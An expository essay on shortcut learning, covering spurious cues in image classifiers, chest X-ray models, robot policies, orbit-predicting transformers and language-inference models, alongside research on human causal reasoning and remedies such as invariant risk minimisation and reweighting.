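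The cues then conflict in 14% of the pictures. The background is right in 9.5% of all pictures and shape in the other 4.5%. Someone who sees the shape of a cow on sand should therefore answer "camel", which has a 68% probability of being right. The best possible combination of the cues follows the background whenever they conflict, so shape only changes how likely the answer is to be right. Take-the-best would give the same answers.

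| Pictures | Best combination from training | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 95% | 90% |
| Random backgrounds | 50% | 90% |
| Swapped backgrounds | 5% | 90% |

An ideal statistician with only these pictures would also rely on the background. More pictures from the same source would not help, because they would confirm that the background is the better predictor. Hermann and colleagues measured a separate fault, which is relying on salient cues more than the best combination of cues would, even on familiar data.

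The background beats shape here only because shape is sometimes wrong. If shape were always right, the background would add nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly point out that people usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the picture contains what determines the label. Ordinary training then has a good chance of finding a rule that keeps working. But the label for an X-ray might come from a biopsy, and because the image only partly reveals the biopsy's result, a spurious cue has more to add.

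### X-ray models that recognise the hospital

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues described comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this gap arose because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia even when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

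Zech and colleagues scored their networks by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana, 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Much of its success on the combined images came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on those images.

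A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and it did not need the metal tokens. When Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether the networks exploited this, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

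| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on familiar hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, but this gain never carried over to Indiana. When pneumonia rates were equal across hospitals, the gap between familiar hospitals and Indiana disappeared. This is much better evidence than the original drop in performance, because the researchers themselves varied how well the cue predicted pneumonia. The losses in Indiana are less certain than the gains elsewhere, because the Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases and each score there could be off by about 0.09 in either direction.

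Data can still contain a spurious cue when a model is trained and tested at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' portable X-rays apart perfectly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%).

Early COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Many learned from positive images from one source and negative images from another, so anything that identified the source also identified the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector from 408 positive X-rays, taken mostly from figures in publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. It lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals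 around Valencia. A detector trained on the Valencia X-rays also did badly elsewhere, even though its positive and negative images came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues then copied the left-or-right marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one. This raised the detector's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image had a similar effect, because patients' positions had differed between the sources.

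They also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Some differences in positioning between positive and negative images were present in both collections, so a detector could keep using them and still seem to work. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) names the chest drain, a treatment for pneumothorax (collapsed lung), as a typical shortcut for diagnosing that condition. Since the drain is an effect of the illness, it may predict the illness at every hospital, but Zech and colleagues point out that a model relying on it could miss emergency department patients who have not been treated yet.

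Careful collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each built to detect one kind of shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

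Newer diagnostic models report many conditions at once, which gives them another way to take shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025) suggests that such a model may use signs of one condition as a substitute for signs of another that often accompanies it. The paper's system edits real X-rays to change a chosen feature, and its tests indicate that leading models may take shortcuts.

### Robots that follow the camera

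A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several of these models on two simulated tasks that involved picking up a bowl from different places. Each task had its own camera viewpoint, so the viewpoint identified the task as reliably as the instruction did.

They then crossed the cues by giving the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other. When the viewpoints differed most, three models (π₀, π₀.₅ and MiniVLA) in 99% or 100% of trials attempted the task that matched the viewpoint, and they almost never did the instructed task. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never attempted the wrong task, but it completed the right one in only 10% of trials. Failure under new conditions therefore does not by itself show that a model has taken a shortcut.

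The same thing happened with a physical robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. In the demonstrations, a purple cup and a blue towel in the background always went with "left", and a green cup without the towel with "right". One model succeeded in all 40 trials that kept these pairings and in none of the 40 that broke them. When cup colour was the only misleading cue, the same model followed it in 17.5% of the trials that broke the pairing.

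Gerigk and colleagues conclude that shortcuts depend on the model as well as the data, because models trained on the same demonstrations behaved very differently. Research on X-rays suggests that the model matters less. DeGrave and colleagues found the same drop in performance with much simpler models, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* cites a comparison across four X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust.

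The cow example suggests why both can be true. In the X-ray collections, knowing the source improved predictions, so a learner could fit the data better by using it. In the robot demonstrations, viewpoint and instruction always matched, like shape and location in the stars-and-moons pictures, so which one the model used depended on its design and earlier training.

The robot study also bears on Kahneman's distinction between a mistaken impression and a failure to check it. Gerigk and colleagues blocked information from the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. In the models they examined, the image pushed the early layers towards the action that matched the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, the later layers used the instruction to correct this, but in the models prone to shortcuts the correction was weak or even in the wrong direction. This at least roughly parallels the human case, though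 nothing suggests that the network detects that the viewpoint is misleading.

Agents that learn from rewards can acquire a wrong goal in the same way, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The best-known example is from CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that when they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still skilfully avoiding obstacles. Later that year, Rohin Shah and colleagues described an agent that had learned to follow an expert partner and kept following when a different partner led it into penalties. Similarly, π₀ went for the wrong bowl instead of moving at random.

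### Learning from several environments

A learner that cannot identify the spurious cue from pooled data may be able to if it knows where each example came from. Suppose the cow and camel pictures came in equal numbers from two countries. The background was right in 98% of pictures from one country and 92% from the other, while shape was right in 90% from both. Across all the pictures, the background is still right 95% of the time, so a learner has to compare the two countries to find that the background's reliability varies and shape's does not. This is why Arjovsky and colleagues object to the standard practice of shuffling data before training.

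Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a rule whose outputs mean the same thing in every environment. To give the right probabilities, a model that used only the background would need log-odds of 3.9 in the first country and 2.4 in the second. A model that used only shape would need 2.2 in both. The practical version of IRM minimises the sum, over all environments e, of

R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²

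R_e is the average loss in environment e, Φ is the model's output, and w is a multiplier fixed at 1. The slope is zero if scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. A model that relies on the background would reduce its loss by scaling its output up in one country and down in the other, so it incurs a penalty. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

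Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured digits. The label depended on whether the digit was below 5, but they reversed it at random for a quarter of the pictures, so a rule based on the digit alone could be expected to score at most 75%. Colour matched the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. An ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. A network trained with IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73% of a network that saw only grey pictures.

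Others have had less success on similar problems:

- In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ordinary training with either of two ways of dividing the data into environments, although a network that saw only grey pictures solved the task perfectly.
- *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version can fail on coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the stable cue and the digit the unstable one.
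- In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), IRM with one training procedure had a loss of 0.69 on coloured digits in both training and test. A model that always gives two answers equal probability has exactly this loss, so the network had apparently avoided the penalty by learning nothing. With another procedure it did better, but a modified method came closer to a model that ignored colour by design.

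Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds the stable rule, but their proof covers only linear models, not neural networks. It also requires enough environments that differ in the right ways, which can mean about 19 environments for ten input variables. IRM clearly defines what a learner should look for, but these results don't show that it can find it dependably.

### Reweighting and intervention

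A simpler remedy is to give rare combinations more weight. Among 1,000 of the cow and camel pictures, about 950 have the expected background and 50 do not. If each of the 50 counts 19 times, the two groups have equal weight, the background predicts no better than chance, and the best rule uses shape. But half of the total weight then rests on 50 pictures. By the standard formula for effective sample size, the weighted data are equivalent to only about 190 equally weighted pictures. Reweighting also cannot work if every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, because the data then contain no rare combinations, as in the worst COVID-19 collections.

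The choice of groups matters, because reweighting whole countries in the example above could never bring the background's reliability below 92%, and the background would still be more reliable than shape. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that training to minimise the worst error across environments amounts to minimising a weighted average of their errors. In their example with x₁ and x₂, no such average leads to the stable rule.

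Zech and colleagues' set with equal pneumonia rates across hospitals is in effect a reweighted dataset, and it removed the benefit of recognising the hospital. But the network trained on it scored 0.732 on the Indiana images, compared with 0.815 for the network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH images, perhaps because the second network had far more images to learn from. The two estimates are too uncertain to rank the networks with confidence.

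Researchers can also intervene on the cue. Pasting each animal onto a random background would make the background useless as a cue from the start. Gerigk and colleagues intervened inside the model, using a method they call task scrubbing. During training, an extra classifier is trained to identify the task from the visual features, while the part of the model that produces those features is trained to make this difficult. Because the visual features keep changing, the instruction becomes a more reliable guide to the task than they are.

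In the simulated bowl tasks, scrubbing raised π₀'s success on crossed trials from 0% to 48% and cut its shortcut rate from 99% to 0%, with almost no loss under familiar conditions. SmolVLA's success rose from 10% to 73%. On the physical robot, the model that had always followed the cup and towel succeeded in every crossed trial after scrubbing. The method was less reliable for π₀.₅, which kept taking the shortcut about 90% of the time in one of three training runs and did worse on familiar trials.

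These improvements are large, but the researchers chose each model's scrubbing strength partly by its success on crossed trials, which they could not have done without knowing which cue would fail. All the experiments also involved only two tasks. In both reweighting and scrubbing, the knowledge of which cue to trust comes from people, not from the training examples.

### What full robustness would require

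Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a learner cannot cope with every change in its environment without knowing the environment's causal structure. They measure performance by regret, the amount by which the learner's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. They consider changes that are local interventions or random mixtures of these. A local intervention, such as forcing every background to be sand, alters a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables.

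For almost all decision problems that meet the result's assumptions, an agent's optimal decisions under all these changes are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any such change.

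Suppose two worlds produce identical training pictures. In the first, farmers put cows on grass, so the animal determines the background. In the second, the land determines which animal lives there. Now someone assigns the background at random in a share q of cases. In the first world, the background's reliability falls to 0.95 − 0.45q, and the best rule switches from background to shape once q exceeds one ninth. In the second, the animals follow the land, so the background stays 95% reliable and the best rule never switches. An agent that responds correctly must have information about which world it is in, and we can infer the reliability of the two cues from the value of q at which it switches. The proof uses such switching points to reconstruct the whole model.

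The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. Labelling a picture meets this condition, but controlling a robot does not.
- The best decision is not the same under all conditions.
- The agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe, and does so without retraining.

The agent may know which change has occurred, which makes its task easier, so the theorem also covers agents that have to work it out. "Almost all" excludes problems whose probabilities happen to balance so exactly that a variable has no effect on the expected payoff.

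Richens and Everitt expected that the first assumption could be relaxed, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work on agents whose decisions do affect their environment.

The theorem concerns the information in an agent's decisions, not how the agent stores or computes them, so a vast table of correct answers for every possible change would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce a causal model. The pooled pictures are the same in both worlds, so a learner would need further assumptions, or data from after a change, to find out which world it is in. Richens and Everitt make the same point about ordinary supervised learning, which they see as containing a hidden causal discovery problem.

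Full robustness is also a very high standard. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a new treatment, and who must judge risks there without trial and error. To do this well under any treatment, the doctor must know how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another. The gaze heuristic requires much less knowledge, because it only has to cope with changes that leave the geometry of flight intact.

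## Do people grasp deeper causes where learned systems use surface cues?

The pneumonia classifier relied on a hospital's X-ray markers, which have nothing to do with the lungs. The cues people use may seem different, because people usually have some idea why a cue works. A parent who feels a child's hot forehead thinks of an infection, while the classifier had no comparable information about why the markers predicted pneumonia.

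The contrast between deeper causes and surface cues combines three abilities that can occur separately: using a cue that predicts the answer well, representing what connects the cue to the answer, and detecting when the cue has stopped working. Someone who catches a ball with the gaze heuristic uses an excellent cue but probably can't explain the geometry behind it. People can also have a convincing explanation for a cue that predicts nothing.

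### Hidden causes behind appearances

People often classify things as if appearance were only a sign of something deeper. Medin and Ortony (1989), in *Psychological essentialism*, argued that people believe things have deep properties, perhaps unknown ones, in addition to those they can see. The theory concerns what people believe, so it can be true even if species have no essences. It also allows a person to be sure that something inside a tiger makes it a tiger without knowing what that is.

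The psychologist Frank Keil told children stories about altered animals and objects. In one story, doctors dyed a raccoon black, gave it a white stripe and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it, so that it looked and smelled like a skunk. Younger children tended to think it had become a skunk, while older children insisted that it was still a raccoon. Children of all ages accepted that a coffee pot rebuilt as a bird feeder was now a bird feeder, so the older children did not believe that everything keeps its category when it is altered.

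Woo-kyoung Ahn and her colleagues found that the causal links between a category's features also affect how people weigh them. They described imaginary animals that tended to eat fruit, have sticky feet and build nests in trees. Eating fruit caused the sticky feet, which allowed the animals to build the nests. Participants thought an animal that didn't eat fruit was less likely to belong to the category than one that didn't build nests in trees. Psychologists call this the causal status effect. Neither predictivity nor salience easily explains it, because the descriptions presented all three features as typical and differed only in what caused what.

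In both studies, however, the researchers supplied the causal information. They told the children what had happened to the raccoon, and Ahn's participants read which feature caused which. Someone who came across the altered raccoon in the woods would presumably call it a skunk. The studies show that people can use causal knowledge to override a surface cue, but not how often they have that knowledge or think to use it. An image network could not take the same test, because it receives only the picture and not the animal's history.

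### How novices and experts sort physics problems

Physics students are an example of people who have been taught the deeper principles. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked novices and experts to sort mechanics problems by how they would solve them. Novices tended to group problems with similar objects, such as ramps or springs, while experts grouped problems that could be solved with the same law. *Teaching the science of learning* illustrates this with three problems. Novices group the two that look alike, but experts group one of those with the third because conservation of energy applies to both.

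Later studies found a less complete division between experts and novices. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people to judge whether two problems had similar solutions. Experts relied mainly on the principles, but did clearly worse when surface features were also similar. Novices relied mainly on surface features, although they could use the principles. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the sorting task in three introductory classes, partly with the original problems, and reported results that contrast with those of Chi and colleagues.

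The novices' behaviour resembles a learned shortcut. In a textbook chapter on ramps, a picture of a ramp may be a good guide to the method, but a student who relies on it will go wrong when a ramp appears in a problem about energy. Experts also use cues to recognise which principle applies, but their cues are closer to what determines the solution. People therefore also differ in whether they rely on surface cues or grasp deeper causes, partly because of training.

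### Reasons that are missing or mistaken

People sometimes see correlations that are not there. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article describes an experiment in which Loren and Jean Chapman showed participants the diagnoses of imaginary psychiatric patients, each with a drawing of a person that the patient had supposedly made. Because peculiar eyes seemed like a plausible sign of suspiciousness, participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn them. They did so even when the two were negatively correlated in the material.

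Even when a cue is good, people may understand it less well than they think. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Keil measured this. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated their knowledge of facts, film plots and procedures less, so the effect is not just general overconfidence.

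*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that this illusion may be a case of Kahneman's attribute substitution. When people are asked how well they understand how a device works, they may instead consider how well they can operate it. If so, people judge their own causal knowledge partly by a heuristic.

Shallow knowledge can still be useful. Keil argues in *Folkscience* (2003) that people have skeletal expectations about how a domain works, which limit the explanations they consider, and that they rely on others for the details. For example, a patient may trust a blood test because doctors understand it. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), Keil describes lay explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. A person's reason for using a cue can be a real causal theory, a sketch of one, or a belief that somebody else has one.

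### Two causes of one effect

Problems in which two causes can produce the same effect allow a more exact test, because probability theory gives the right answers. Suppose either of two faults, A and B, can turn on a machine's warning light. Each fault is present half the time, independently of the other, and when present has an 80% chance of turning on the light. Something else turns on the light 20% of the time. The table shows how likely fault A is, given what an observer knows.

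| What the observer knows | Probability of fault A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Fault B is present | 50% |
| The light is on | 63% |
| The light is on and B is absent | 81% |
| The light is on and B is present | 54% |

If the observer doesn't know whether the light is on, finding fault B gives no information about fault A. This follows from the Markov condition, the rule that determines which variables in a causal network are independent of one another. Once the observer knows the light is on, finding fault B makes fault A less likely, because B already accounts for the light. Researchers call this explaining away. Someone who reasoned only by association would get both cases wrong. Both faults are associated with the light, so this person would associate them with each other and take finding one as evidence for the other.

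People make errors of this kind. Rehder (2014), in *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, found in five experiments that adults' judgements violated the Markov condition and that they tended to reason associatively. Such answers sometimes came from careful thought, so haste cannot explain all of them. People also tend to explain away too little, so in the example they would lower their estimate for fault A by less than the 27-point difference between the last two rows.

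*Beyond Markov* compares two explanations. People might use one cause to infer the other through their common effect, even when they know nothing about the effect. Or they might favour situations in which all the variables are present or all are absent. The second explanation fitted their judgements better. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025) builds on a related model, the mutation sampler, in which people start from one of those two extremes and imagine other situations by changing one variable at a time. With enough steps the answers become correct, but someone who stops early remains biased towards the starting point. Such a person has the right causal model but uses it incompletely, much as Binz and colleagues' participants seemed to use simple rules because of limited resources.

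Experimenters usually describe the causal network to participants in words. *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* points out that researchers have rarely tested these habits after people have seen many individual cases, even though that experience should help them reason accurately.

Since these problems come in words, researchers can also give them to language models. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) used a task previously given to undergraduates, who had learned about three variables, two of them causes of the third. GPT-4o and Claude 3 showed at least partial explaining away, as people did. Two other models seemed to reason more associatively, without regard to which variables were causes. The study covered only this causal structure, and a model's knowledge of the subject could have influenced its answers, for example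 if it had learned from other texts that the two causes are connected.

Newer results suggest that many models now make fewer of these errors than people. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), most models explained away much more strongly than people, who averaged about 0.1 on a scale where 0 means no explaining away. Most models also correctly treated the causes as independent, while a minority wrongly linked them, as people do. Overloading the prompts made this error more common in models, but still less common than in people.

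Stronger explaining away is not always more accurate. In the warning-light example, a model that lowered its estimate from 81% to 10% would overshoot and end up further from the right answer than a person who stopped at 70%. The models' independence judgements are easier to interpret because the correct effect is zero. Both studies supplied the causal structure in the prompt, so they test whether a model can apply causal structure it is given. A model could do this well without having worked out any causes from data.

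### A transformer that predicts planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would find a deeper cause by itself. Their comparison was with the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which gives very accurate predictions. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

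F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that ellipses cannot solve.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next position from a sequence of the planets' coordinates. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of what it would have been if it had assumed the planet didn't move.

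The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small set of examples for a new task, predicting the force on a planet. They reasoned that a network that had found Newton's law would need only a few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the network's predictions produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three did not include distance. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicted the force in each new case from the two most similar cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law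 from that method's predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had separate heuristics for different tasks. In a broader test that supported this conclusion, they fine-tuned the network separately on 100 small datasets whose answers depended on the masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states.

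The five formulas are weaker evidence than they seem. They all came from the same fine-tuned network's predictions on random samples from one test set. The network may therefore have had one rule too complicated for any short formula to describe, so the search found a different poor approximation each time. The control method also had an advantage because it received the planet's mass directly. The network could hardly infer the mass from the positions, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. The researchers partly offset this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training examples. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses, and again got a wrong formula.

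A small test of language models gave similar results. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining force values. The prompt did not identify the values as forces. Within one solar system the force depends only on the distance, so ten examples could have been enough to find the pattern. Most of the answers were poor. The models' training texts certainly included Newton's law, but the models apparently did not recognise that it applied. This resembles Hardiman and colleagues' finding about novices.

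### Objections to the orbit study

The network could fit its training data without Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets and calculated each orbit from Kepler's equation, so every orbit was an ellipse. The data included no interventions that would make a planet's path anything other than an ellipse. Richens and Everitt proved that agents must have a causal model to cope with such interventions. This network never faced any, so it could have succeeded without a causal model.

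Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found signs that a transformer can learn Kepler's solution. They first identified a problem with the original network's input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a separate word, so the network had to learn from examples which bins were adjacent. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of position from its representations of the bins had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit. A network that can't measure distance accurately will have trouble with a law that depends on distance.

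Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also varied how many past positions a network could see and tested which quantities a linear readout could recover from its internal activity.

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for shape of ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given only two positions of a planet represented the force almost perfectly, while one given 100 represented the ellipse. The network given 100 also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy thus favoured the shape of the orbit over its cause, and the researchers obtained the force by limiting the network's input. Their test was simpler than the original, since every planet orbited a fixed sun of the same mass.

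In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning damages the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that, during fine-tuning, the network stopped using quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This would explain why three of the five formulas contained only masses. When they left the network unchanged and trained only a linear readout of its activity, they recovered the inverse-square relation. In tests on new conditions, correlations with the true values could exceed 0.90 for such readouts but could fall to about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

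Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. Internò and colleagues' networks predicted a simulated supernova explosion badly, but after full fine-tuning they still gave apparently accurate estimates of its energy, because the new training had taught them the answer.

However, a successful readout shows only that the information is present. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that a readout may recover several different quantities from a network without showing which of them the network uses. For orbits, the force may be a by-product of good predictions. A planet's acceleration can be calculated from three successive positions by subtraction, and multiplying it by the mass gives the force. A network that represents the last two positions and the next one precisely enough therefore contains the force, whether or not it uses any law. But good predictions do not automatically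 produce a good representation of the force, since Liu and colleagues' most accurate networks represented it less well.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, also distinguish between having physical information and using it. They trained transformers to predict both orbits and each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Training on angular momentum improved the orbit forecasts, although the networks did not use their angular momentum output to make them. But the researchers warn that a better readout of a physical quantity does not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

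The gains were clearer when physics was part of the calculation. Christou and colleagues trained networks to forecast a pendulum's swing from two pictures. One version learned an energy function and calculated each movement from it. Its average error in the angle over 400 steps was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for a version that repeatedly predicted its own next visual features. The energy-based predictions worked partly because the researchers had supplied the general form of the equations.

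The orbit study therefore shows that a network can learn an excellent cue and still be unable to apply the underlying law to a new task after ordinary fine-tuning. The study does not rule out that the network had learned something of the law, but knowledge that disappears during fine-tuning is of limited value to someone who wants to use the network on new problems.

### Noticing that a cue has stopped working

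A person who knows why a cue works can recognize that it will fail before making any mistakes. For example, someone who knows that haze blurs outlines can see the haze and distrust the blur. A system without that kind of knowledge has to learn from its errors, which requires being given the right answers.

People often don't use this advantage. The Chapmans' participants, for example, kept their belief about peculiar eyes despite contrary evidence. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults recognise their illusion of understanding once they have tried to explain something. But recognising a gap in one's knowledge of zippers is different from noticing that a cue has failed. With feedback, people can also find exceptions to a rule that used to work, as many of Rubruck and colleagues' participants did with the bugs.

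An ordinary trained network has no such feedback once its parameters are fixed, though some networks can still adjust. Binz and colleagues' network adjusted within each problem, but it received the right answer after every choice. One of Gerigk and colleagues' robot models partly corrected for a misleading viewpoint, but it also had the instruction as a source of information.

Liu and colleagues' orbit networks illustrate how a system can correct errors without detecting them. When a network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. In the first version, small errors grew until the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, and the network kept predicting. The researchers largely solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to continue sensibly from slightly wrong ones.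 This prepared the network for small random errors like the ones they had added, but it would not enable the network to detect that a passing star had pulled the planet off its ellipse.

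## Do language models compute by rules or by many small cues?

The orbit experiments judged a network mainly by its predictions and by what a readout could recover from its activity. Researchers have examined language models more closely, by writing sentences that mislead a model if it relies on a particular cue and by tracing which parts of a model produce the answer to a sum.

### Word overlap and sentence templates

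In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by analysing the grammar, or by checking whether every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The word check gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", because the words still match but the first sentence no longer implies the second.

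*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether four models could tell if one sentence implies another. The models had been trained on MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. The most advanced, Google's language model BERT, was right on 84% of ordinary MNLI test pairs. The researchers then generated 30,000 pairs in which the second sentence used only words from the first, and in half of them the right answer was no. All four models nearly always answered yes to these pairs. When the right answer was no, they were mostly less than 10% accurate, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got every pair wrong in which the subject and object had changed places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

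The training data encouraged this. In 2,419 of the MNLI pairs, the first sentence contained all the words of the second, and in 2,158 of those the answer was yes, so the cue had a validity of 89%. Of the 261 counterexamples, 133 had a negation only in the first sentence ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could handle them with a separate rule. Only 128 others remained in the whole collection. BERT probably could have done better, because another researcher had found that it performed well on grammatical tasks that require distinguishing subjects from objects.

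When the researchers added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, most of the models did very well on new ones. But BERT could learn a new shortcut. In one version of this training, the answer was no for all the added passive sentences, and BERT then got every passive pair wrong when the answer was yes.

People found the pairs hard too, but made different mistakes. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with similar accuracy when the answer was yes (75%) and when it was no (77%), so their errors did not come from a habit of accepting matching words. Three linguists averaged 97%.

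Newer measurements show that the problem is smaller in larger models but has not disappeared. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT correctly answered only 9.5% of the word-overlap pairs whose answer was no, and the paper's remedy raised this to about 54%. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports accuracies of 39.2% for a LLaMA model and 45.1% for a Qwen model on a broader set of such pairs. Both models had learned the task from a small part of MNLI, so these figures do not show how they would answer without that training.

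*Caliper* (2026) tested nine leading models on two sets of questions about causes and hypothetical events. Removing familiar words reduced average accuracy by 29.6 percentage points on one set and 18.0 on the other. The models evidently depended on these words, but some of that dependence may be legitimate, since a person can't work out what would happen if a glass fell without knowing what a glass is.

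Models can also rely on the grammatical form of a sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech. To study this, they trained OLMo-2, an open language model, on sentences that linked pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact had its own sentence template, so the template always indicated the type of answer, such as a country or a genre.

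The largest version tested was 94% accurate with the usual template and 40% accurate with one from another kind of fact. Replacing key words with their opposites lowered accuracy with the usual template only to 93%. However, the nonsense question about Paris is not typical, as the three sizes of the model gave the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time when random words filled the usual template. The training sentences also stated only that two things were associated, so the template was partly a legitimate cue to which fact was wanted.

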